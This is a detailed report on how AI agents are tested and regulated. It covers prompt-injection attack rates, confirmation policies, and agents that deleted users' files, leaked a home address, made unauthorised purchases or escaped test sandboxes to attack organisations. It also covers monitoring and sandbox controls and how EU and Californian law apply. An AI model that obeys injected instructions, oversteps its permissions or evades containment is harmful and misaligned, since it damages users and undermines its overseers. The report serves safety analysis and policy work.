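The reviewer generally performed well but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised something. With 30 examples in a category, one missed action changes the result by more than three percentage points, so the size of that weakness is uncertain. It still matters because a person supervising an agent can clear up an ambiguous instruction in seconds, whereas a dot working overnight must interpret it or stop and wait. OpenAI requires approval for purchases, so the dot doesn't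 have to work out whether the user has already authorised one.

Less than 24 hours before OpenAI announced dots, it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. TechSpot reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised actions. Dots use software to make the older Astra more persistent. Releasing dots is compatible with holding back the newer model if the time budget lets a model work longer without making it more willing to cross a limit. Most of OpenAI's tests found this. The exception was the chain of tasks, where longer work gave the agent more occasions to misjudge what it was allowed to do.

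### Meta's Muse

Meta's always-on agent, Muse, has already had failures of the kind OpenAI tested for. According to TechSpot, Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person over. After employees raised privacy concerns, Meta also ended an internal experiment in which human contractors handled some of Muse's calls. A rating of the underlying model could not have covered that experiment, because people did part of the agent's work.

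Neither incident is relevant to the cyber threshold in Meta's safety framework, since a model far below it could still give away an address. The useful comparison with dots is therefore about permissions. OpenAI's auto-review tests cover disclosing private information to unauthorised recipients, which Muse did on Marketplace.

Other companies can also change what such an agent can do, so a developer's assessment of the agent's reach can become outdated even if the product stays the same. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly, and TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from OpenAI and Google too.

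### The reviews of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI described staged safeguards that require a model to pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. Before and during staff use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour, and after release it must also protect against misuse by customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training runs have no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

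These reviews happen when a model moves from one stage to the next. Launching a new agent on a model that customers already use does not move the model to a new stage, so a launch like that of dots would not trigger the reviews as described. They would apply if OpenAI first trained a new version of the model for the product, as it did for Operator and the early Codex models.

OpenAI can still require a decision, as it did for dots seven weeks earlier, because the Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes to an existing model's deployment. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework appears to cover such products too. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if new integrations increase the risk. Connecting Astra to thousands of apps and letting it work unattended could clearly increase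 the risk, but the rule applies only if someone first judges that it has.

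## Agent hazards that the frameworks' risk categories leave out

Muse gave a stranger its user's home address, a typical failure of agents in practice. An agent may obey an instruction hidden in a web page, delete the wrong folder, leak private data, make a purchase it should have refused, or compile a profile of someone from scattered public facts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic test for many of these hazards and build safeguards against them. The test results affect the product but do not determine its rating under a frontier safety framework.

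### A second track beside the ratings

In Operator's system card, OpenAI rated the agent on four frontier risk categories in one chapter and dealt with everyday hazards in another. It sorted those hazards by source: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and websites designed to trick the agent. Operator could have done badly on all three and still kept its Low and Medium ratings in the frontier categories.

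Google separates the two tracks even more clearly. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use placed the model outside the Frontier Safety Framework but listed three risks that the company did address: deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, accidental failures such as an irreversible action, and the release of sensitive or harmful information.

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic still separates agent hazards from the risk categories in its framework. For Claude Opus 5, it reported prompt injection under "agentic safety", separately from the evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

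Results on the second track can still delay a product. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of unauthorised actions, which have no threshold in its framework. But the cards for Operator, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use do not state what rate of mistakes or successful attacks would have stopped the release, whereas a framework states in advance what a High rating requires.

### Mistakes and confirmations

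OpenAI tested a version of Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from customers, such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have undone within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. The reminder is probably the most serious, because the user might not notice the error until after missing a dose.

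OpenAI's main remedy was to make the agent ask before it acted. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applies equally to the five serious errors in the 100 tasks, one would remain for every 200 tasks, and a person who gives the agent five tasks a day would encounter one about every 40 days. This estimate is uncertain because the serious error rate before confirmations could plausibly have been anywhere between 2% and 11% with so few tasks, and because a confirmation helps only if the user spots the mistake.

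OpenAI therefore also trained Operator to refuse some high-stakes tasks outright, such as banking transactions. In a test with synthetic examples, it refused 94% of them. Operator also used a watch mode on sites such as email services, which ChatGPT agent later kept.

ChatGPT agent had more tools than Operator but asked for confirmation about as often. OpenAI measured a rate of 91% for ChatGPT agent, compared with 90.8% for Operator on GPT-4o and 92.1% on o3. ChatGPT agent was much more reliable before actions that OpenAI considered critical, asking in every test that involved changing permissions on a document and in 99.9% of those that involved high-stakes messages.

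Google requires confirmation before its browser model completes a payment, opens health or financial records, sends a message or changes files. Its terms forbid developers from bypassing confirmation where it is required. Google DeepMind lets "a developer or user" give the confirmation, so the person whose money is at stake may not always be the one who approves. Google did not publish how often the model stops for confirmation when it should.

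### Prompt injection in the agents of 2025

A confirmation also gives the user a chance to stop an attack. For Operator, OpenAI collected 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The attacks worked in 62% of cases without defences, 47% when OpenAI only added instructions to the prompt, and 23% against the final model. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered one of them truly concerning.

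A separate monitor watched the screen and paused Operator if it detected a likely injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts taken from testing sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. The 99% partly reflects attacks OpenAI had just learned about, so the detection rate for new methods would be closer to the earlier 79%.

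Deep Research did far better in its own test. OpenAI tried five kinds of attack, each in a text-only version and one with images. Before safety training, between 1.5% and 18.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the attack. After training, the range was 0% to 2.6%, and the highest figure was one success in 38 attempts.

All five attacks were designed to corrupt the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend a particular website. None was designed to steal data, although OpenAI named data theft as the other main danger. An attacker could tell the agent to open a web address containing the user's password or access key, then read the secret from the website's records. OpenAI responded by preventing Deep Research from constructing arbitrary addresses. This rule gives some protection even after an injection succeeds, so it depends less on the model's judgment than training against injections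 does.

ChatGPT agent needed to visit and use more of the web, and OpenAI warned that a prompt injection could do more damage because the agent had several tools at once. The visual-browser results below show the share of attacks that each product resisted.

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator on o3 | Operator on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
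| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The new agent was best at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse than Operator on o3 at resisting both kinds of data theft. The last row matters most for a product with connectors to email and files, because an agent can fetch secrets from them. A third of the attacks in that test succeeded, but OpenAI tested the model without the monitors, confirmations and network limits around it, so fewer would succeed against a customer. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so that an attacker could not extract information stored from earlier conversations.

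Anthropic published similar figures when it began its trial of Claude for Chrome in August 2025. It ran 123 attacks across 29 scenarios in "autonomous mode", in which the extension acts without asking. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), 23.6% succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude emptied the user's inbox without asking for confirmation.

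Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a product without complete protection. If ten different attacks on the extension in autonomous mode each have an 11.2% chance of success, at least one succeeds about 70% of the time, which supports his concern, since an attacker can easily send ten emails. But Anthropic did not recommend that mode, and the figure does not apply when the extension asks before taking risky actions.

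### Private data, forbidden purchases and profiles

An agent can also leak data without an attacker, for example by typing a detail from the user's files into an online form. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent by hand on eight tasks with a high risk of such a leak, and it passed all eight. Eight tasks is a very small sample for a product that can read a person's email. An agent that leaked data on one task in ten would still pass all eight about 43% of the time.

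OpenAI also forbids ChatGPT agent from doing some tasks even when the user asks for them, including gambling, buying regulated goods and transferring money between accounts. The agent refused 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling. It refused only 89% of high-stakes ones such as transfers, compared with 98% for Operator on o3, so the more capable product did worse, as it did on data theft.

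Profiles of individuals pose a different privacy problem, because every fact in them may already be public. A person's address, hobbies, relatives and past employers might be on separate websites, where few people would connect them. Deep Research was built to connect such information, and OpenAI recognised that this could make it easier to assemble a profile for misuse. OpenAI revised its rules on personal data, trained the model on new examples and added a system-level blocklist. It tested the result with 200 synthetic requests and 55 written by hand. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that the model refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy.

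These refusals protect people who are not customers and never see a confirmation box. Confirmations help prevent other harms, but a user who wants the profile has no reason to stop the agent, so protection here has to come from the model's training and OpenAI's monitoring.

### The figures for 2026

Attack success rates fell sharply over the following year. Anthropic reported a rate below 0.08% for its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.8 in an internal test that combines attack techniques known to work. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* adds that no attack from the test first developed for the 2025 trial succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in Cowork.

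The Decoder reported that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but that outside attackers in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan had a 2.0% success rate against it after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The article also noted that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested dots separately, because these always-on agents read a steady stream of messages from strangers. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them written by an automated attacker. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. In a second test, the attacker revised a single email after each failure, and all 2,638 valid attempts failed.

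Human testers, who impersonated colleagues, shopping sites and other agents, had more success. Their early findings led OpenAI to tighten its rules on sensitive disclosures and confirmations. OpenAI retested selected scenarios and launched dots while still working on known weaknesses. It reasoned that the remaining attacks needed a lot of preparation, usually worked only with very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to repeat. The automated result of zero is therefore good evidence that mass-produced attacks would fail, but weaker evidence that a patient person with one target would.

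OpenAI also measured harm without an outside attacker, in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The table shows the share of runs that had each bad outcome, with and without the default confirmation policy for customers.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
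| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but hardly changed Astra's, which suggests that Astra had already learned most of what the policy requires during training. The policy did not reduce data leaks. A person may approve an email without noticing that it contains something the recipient should not see, and an agent may not recognise that it should ask.

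The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol on an internal benchmark of the hardest business scenarios. In the workplace tests above, the reduction is 82% without the policy and 62.5% with it. The 62.5% figure is the closest to what a customer switching from Sol would experience, but the tests are deliberately difficult and do not estimate everyday rates.

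### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The next table lists the main injection results as attack success rates. The results come from separate tests, so they cannot be used to rank the products.

| Product or model | Date | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions | 23% |
| Deep Research | February 2025 | Attempts to change the answer | 0–2.6% |
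| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 5% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Active data theft, visual browser | 33% |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | 123 attacks, autonomous mode | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5% |
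| Dots | September 2026 | 16,600 automated emails | 0% |

Operator's 23% is much worse than Deep Research's results, but OpenAI chose Operator's scenarios because the attacks in them had worked before. Such a test will produce a high rate even for a fairly robust agent. The rates also depend on the number of attempts. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. This conversion is rough because some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others.

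Some companies test the model alone, and others include its safeguards. Some companies use a fixed list of attacks, while Anthropic has also used an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques until something works. A fixed list gets easier for each new generation of models because developers train against the kinds of attack on it. Opus 5 scored zero on one test and 2.0% on another, so publishing only the first result would make the model look better.

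The two Gray Swan rows are the closest to a common measure, but they would support choosing Claude as the safer option only if both companies' systems were known to have faced the same attacks with equivalent safeguards. Comparisons within one test, such as Sol against Astra or Claude for Chrome before and after its safeguards, are much more reliable.

### Two accidents with Claude

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach. Claude apologised and blamed its "own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally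 deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

Two months earlier, Claude Code had reportedly deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, although the developer had told it to change only a test copy. Cross attributes the error to a Windows directory junction, a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. Claude misjudged where the test copy ended and deleted files in the real project. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the account as an allegation, so the details are less certain than in Baude's case.

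The agent had been told to stay within the test copy, but it deleted real files, at more than 460 a second. A user watching the screen could have done little once the command started. Useful protections therefore either act before the command runs, such as a confirmation step or a sandbox with no access to the real files, or allow recovery afterwards, such as a backup the agent can't reach.

Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, described another case, in which the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its count also can't be used to calculate an error rate without the number of tasks the agents performed.

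### The severity bar

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of these accidents comes close to that threshold. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many smaller harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size.

OpenAI gives a risk a rated category only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be severe, there must be a plausible path to it from the capability, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The outcome must also be new, meaning that people could not have achieved it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

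OpenAI's criteria for risk categories allow it to leave out both prompt injection and accidental deletion. Prompt injection is easy to measure and can cause immediate harm, such as an emptied inbox, but the usual damage is far too small to qualify. The harm also isn't new since 2021, the baseline OpenAI uses, because criminals were already stealing data and money by deceiving people long before then. Accidental deletion fails to qualify for similar reasons.

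Keeping these hazards separate also makes practical sense because capability thresholds require stronger safeguards as a model becomes more able, whereas better training can reduce a model's vulnerability to injection even as its abilities grow. Astra, for example, is the first OpenAI model at Critical in cybersecurity and also the company's most resistant to injection. Rating injection on the High and Critical scale would therefore make little sense. Developers could instead set a maximum acceptable attack rate for each type of product, which would suit the problem better and wouldn't require changing their frameworks' categories.

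### Small losses, many users

The bar is easier to defend for a single accident than for the total harm from many. Suppose 10 million people each give an agent five tasks a day, one task in 200 ends in a serious error, as in the rough estimate for Operator, and each error costs $50 on average. The number of users and the cost per error are invented. The agent would make 250,000 serious errors a day, which would cost about $4.6 billion a year. With a billion users, the annual cost would be about $456 billion, which is within the range that OpenAI calls severe.

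OpenAI could answer that such losses build up gradually, giving the company time to correct the model or withdraw the product. The fifth criterion excludes harms of that kind. This is a good answer for errors that users report, such as a wrong grocery order. It is weaker for leaked data, which can't be made secret again, and for errors that users never trace to the agent. Newer agents also seem to make fewer mistakes than Operator did, though people now trust them with more.

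A successful injection could also cause large-scale harm much faster than ordinary mistakes, which are scattered among users, because an attacker can send the same message to every user. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. An attack that works on one model might therefore work on many companies' products on the same day.

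An injected agent could also be the first step in a severe attack. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds concern what a model can break into, but an agent that works for a network administrator may already have the passwords, so an attacker who takes control of it needs much less hacking skill from the model. Gray Swan's scenarios include system compromise and data destruction, which shows that testers take this route seriously. No incident described here had consequences on that scale, so the argument remains a forecast. It still gives developers a reason to consider injection when they judge whether the safeguards on a highly rated model are sufficient, even if they never rate injection separately.

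### How many agents have safety documents

Most companies that sell agents publish too little for outsiders to make either judgment. Only four of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index had their own system cards, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23. Developers published capability scores for nine agents, often without comparable safety information.

The gap is wider for the products that act most freely. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, such as guardrails, sandboxing and known incidents. For the five browser agents, 60% of these fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy and that only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Staufer argues there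 that many developers focus on the underlying language model, although much of an agent's behaviour comes from its planning, tools, memory and policies.

Perplexity's Comet is the clearest example. It works with very little supervision, and the index found no safety evaluation or outside test of it. In 2025, security researchers showed that text on a malicious page could make Comet carry out commands, and that a specially written web address could extract data from services connected to Comet. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no results showing how well Comet resisted it.

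System cards do not always include useful numbers either. Google's, one of the four, gives no rate for injections, mistakes or confirmations. The index also records only what companies had made public by the end of 2025, and developers commented substantively on only four of its 30 entries, so some companies may have run tests that they never published. The index's researchers did not test the agents.

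## How EU and Californian law treat agents built on frontier models

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 turn some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. Both laws attach those duties mainly to the trained model, so they cover an agent product largely through the model inside it. The laws differ most when a developer gives an existing model new tools. The EU's code of practice names additional tools as a possible reason to reassess the model, while California lets each developer describe how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new public report.

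### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under the Act, as published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that books flights is such a system, and it contains a general-purpose model.

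The strictest model rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class, and the European Commission can add others. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market under its own name) must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

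A company that makes both the model and the agent has the duties that apply to each. When a provider builds its own model into a system and releases that system, the model also counts as being on the market. OpenAI would therefore have to follow the model rules even if it offered a model only inside ChatGPT agent. The rules for systems depend largely on use, so an agent that screens job applicants would face stricter requirements than one that books flights.

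A recent amendment also gives such a company a single supervisor for most of its products. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Commission's AI Office alone oversees systems when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model, with exceptions that include systems for law enforcement and border management. Digital Policy Alert dates the change to 2 August 2026. The AI Office can therefore examine both OpenAI's risk assessment of GPT-6 Astra and the permissions OpenAI gives to dots.

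The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, and treats everything the provider later does to it as part of the same model. On this reading, o3 Operator was a version of o3, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google excluded Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from its own framework because of the model's narrow interface, but would have no equivalent exemption under the Act, which requires providers to keep assessing a systemic-risk model throughout its life.

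This broad definition can also delay a developer's duties. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027. Google released its browser model in October 2025, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available before the cutoff, so the browser version arguably has the later deadline too. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

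### How the Code of Practice brings tools into the tests

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). In its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state that the chapter covers models with systemic risk and "not AI systems". But when companies that sign the code assess a model, they must also consider the software around it and the computing power it will have when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

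Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. By the time the code appeared, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and stopped rating autonomy, but signatories have to consider both. The code lists computer use, long-term planning, access to tools and the level of human oversight among the possible sources of these risks. Giving a model a browser can therefore increase its estimated risk even if its weights stay the same.

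For agents, the most important rules are those on elicitation. A signatory must test its model with at least the skill and resources of the attackers it is worried about. It must also test the model in the way it expects people to use it, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected uses include products the signatory has planned or considered, and known uses of similar models unless it can rule out the same use of its own.

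Suppose a developer plans to sell a model as a browser agent in May but tests it in March with written questions alone. The developer would fall short of the code in March, before the agent existed. Developers have made comparable promises voluntarily, but a signatory must describe to the AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities. The office can also ask for more samples of the model's test outputs.

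The code also requires enough time and computing for sufficiently long test runs and for repeats. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators. After release, a company that sells its own agents must monitor the model as part of those products, so Anthropic would have to monitor how people use Claude in Claude Code, not only in chat.

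### Which changes require an updated report

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer has to update it on reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The code's examples include:

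- a material change in what the model can do, such as through further training, additional tools or more computing at run time;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into AI systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one.

If the developer causes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must also send an update every six months for its most capable models unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or it will release a stronger model in less than a month.

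Adding a tool requires an update only if the change is material and casts doubt on the original explanation, which a calendar connector would rarely do. The developer still makes this judgment, as it does under its voluntary framework, but it has less freedom to decide after the fact. If its March report assumed that the model would have no terminal, the AI Office can point to that assumption when the developer adds one in May.

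The developer does not have to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. It could keep its biology results and redo only the hacking tests, much as OpenAI retested Operator in two of four categories. The code also requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The developer chooses these points and must justify them. It can base them on changes in tools or user access as well as on training effort, so they could cover an agent that needed no new training.

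A signatory can rely more heavily on an earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, and three conditions must hold. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must be no known difference, including in tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. A model that qualifies for a risk does not need outside evaluators for it, and one that qualifies for every risk is also exempt from the six-monthly updates.

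o3 Operator might have met these conditions in biology, where OpenAI found it weaker than o3. Gemini 3.6 Flash would have had more difficulty. It was much better at machine learning engineering than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model whose results Google relied on. That skill is probably relevant to loss of control, which in the code includes AI systems that improve other AI systems.

Benchmarks of the model alone cannot distinguish Dots from Astra in Codex, because both run on the same weights. OpenAI would have to explain why Dots' connections to thousands of apps and long unattended work did not materially increase each risk.

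### When an outside company becomes a model provider

Many agents are built by companies that did not train the underlying model. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

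If the original model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train (an invented figure), an outside company would need more than 10²⁶ FLOP of further training to meet the test. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. A company that modified a systemic-risk model this much would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

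Adding a browser, a terminal and a planning loop requires no training, so the startup's share is zero however much the tools improve the model's performance. The Commission justifies its test by the data and computing a modification uses, and adding tools uses neither. The test can therefore miss the large gains that a better scaffold sometimes brings, and the original provider has to account for them instead.

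The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), reads the computing threshold as applying only to outside companies, so a model's original provider cannot use it to excuse itself. On that reading, the amount of extra computing OpenAI used to train o3 into Operator would have made no difference to whether the result was a new model. Some changes that customers request may also count as the provider's own. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, and the developer usually keeps the weights in that arrangement.

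### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the model rules. Its first known inquiries concern agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report, in October, that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies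 monitor the use of their models.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

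Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The doubters' main argument is that both escapes happened during testing and that the Act exempts research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

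Whether EU law applies may depend on which models escaped. If one came from the same pre-training run as a product already on sale in the EU, the Commission could treat it as a version of that product's model, and the exemption would be hard to use. If it came from a new run, those who doubt that the law applies have the stronger argument. The Commission also counts a model as being on the market when a company uses it internally for work essential to a product, but this description fits a coding agent maintaining a live service better than a model in a safety test.

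An agent on sale in the EU contains a model on the EU market, so the research exemption gives its developer little help. But neither inquiry concerns a product that customers use, and there is still no decision on how large a change in tools must be before the Commission expects an updated report.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with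 annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliated companies' revenue.

A catastrophic risk under the law is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
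- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far below the harm that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe. But the conditions exclude much of what agents have done. People still directed the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, so a similar campaign might not meet the condition about human oversight even if it caused $1 billion in damage. Millions of small mistakes by a shopping agent would not qualify either, because the losses would not come from a single incident.

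The two laws differ in a similar way on incident reporting. An EU signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning about the model's role. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". A break-in by an escaped agent would count only if it caused death or injury, did harm on the catastrophic scale, or involved the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

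SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex concerns this duty. The developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those assessments could cover agents that never go on sale.

### Whether new tools make a "substantially modified" model

A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This duty is already in effect, according to National Law Review. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results in the report, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

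The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide when a model meets that description. A developer could choose a rule that counts new tools, a rule that counts only new training, or a rule too vague to tell which changes count.

Most of the law's wording suggests that adding tools to a model does not by itself modify it. The law defines a frontier model by its training, and its examples of material modifications are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To "deploy" a model can mean making it available for "combination with other software", which implies that the other software, such as a browser or a terminal, is separate from the model.

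The best argument on the other side is that the law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and can influence physical or virtual environments. That resembles the EU's definition of a system more than its definition of a model. A machine that gains the ability to run programs and send email has arguably changed as a system, even with the same weights. The law's purpose also supports this reading, since the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack depends heavily on the tools a model has.

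The narrower reading is probably right for an ordinary wrapper. The law requires a report on a modified version of the model, and a developer that hasn't changed the weights can reasonably argue that it hasn't made one. A court might be less likely to accept this argument if the developer's own framework treated new tools as a substantial change. Anthropic's proposal for a federal transparency law uses the same phrase, requiring developers to update their published documents when they substantially modify a model.

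New York's RAISE Act was still pending when California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, and its main duties were then due to start on 1 January 2027. It also applies to large developers of frontier models, so how to treat an unchanged model with new tools could become an issue in New York too.

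### One model with a browser and a terminal

Suppose a large developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above both thresholds, then assessed it in March and sold it as a chatbot. In May the developer added a browser and a terminal without further training. In June a startup built a similar agent by connecting its own browser and terminal to the same model through the developer's API. For the table, also suppose that the developer has signed the EU code.

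| Who adds the tools | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in May | Updates its report before release if the tools materially undermine the March explanation | Publishes a new report only if the change makes the model "substantially modified" |
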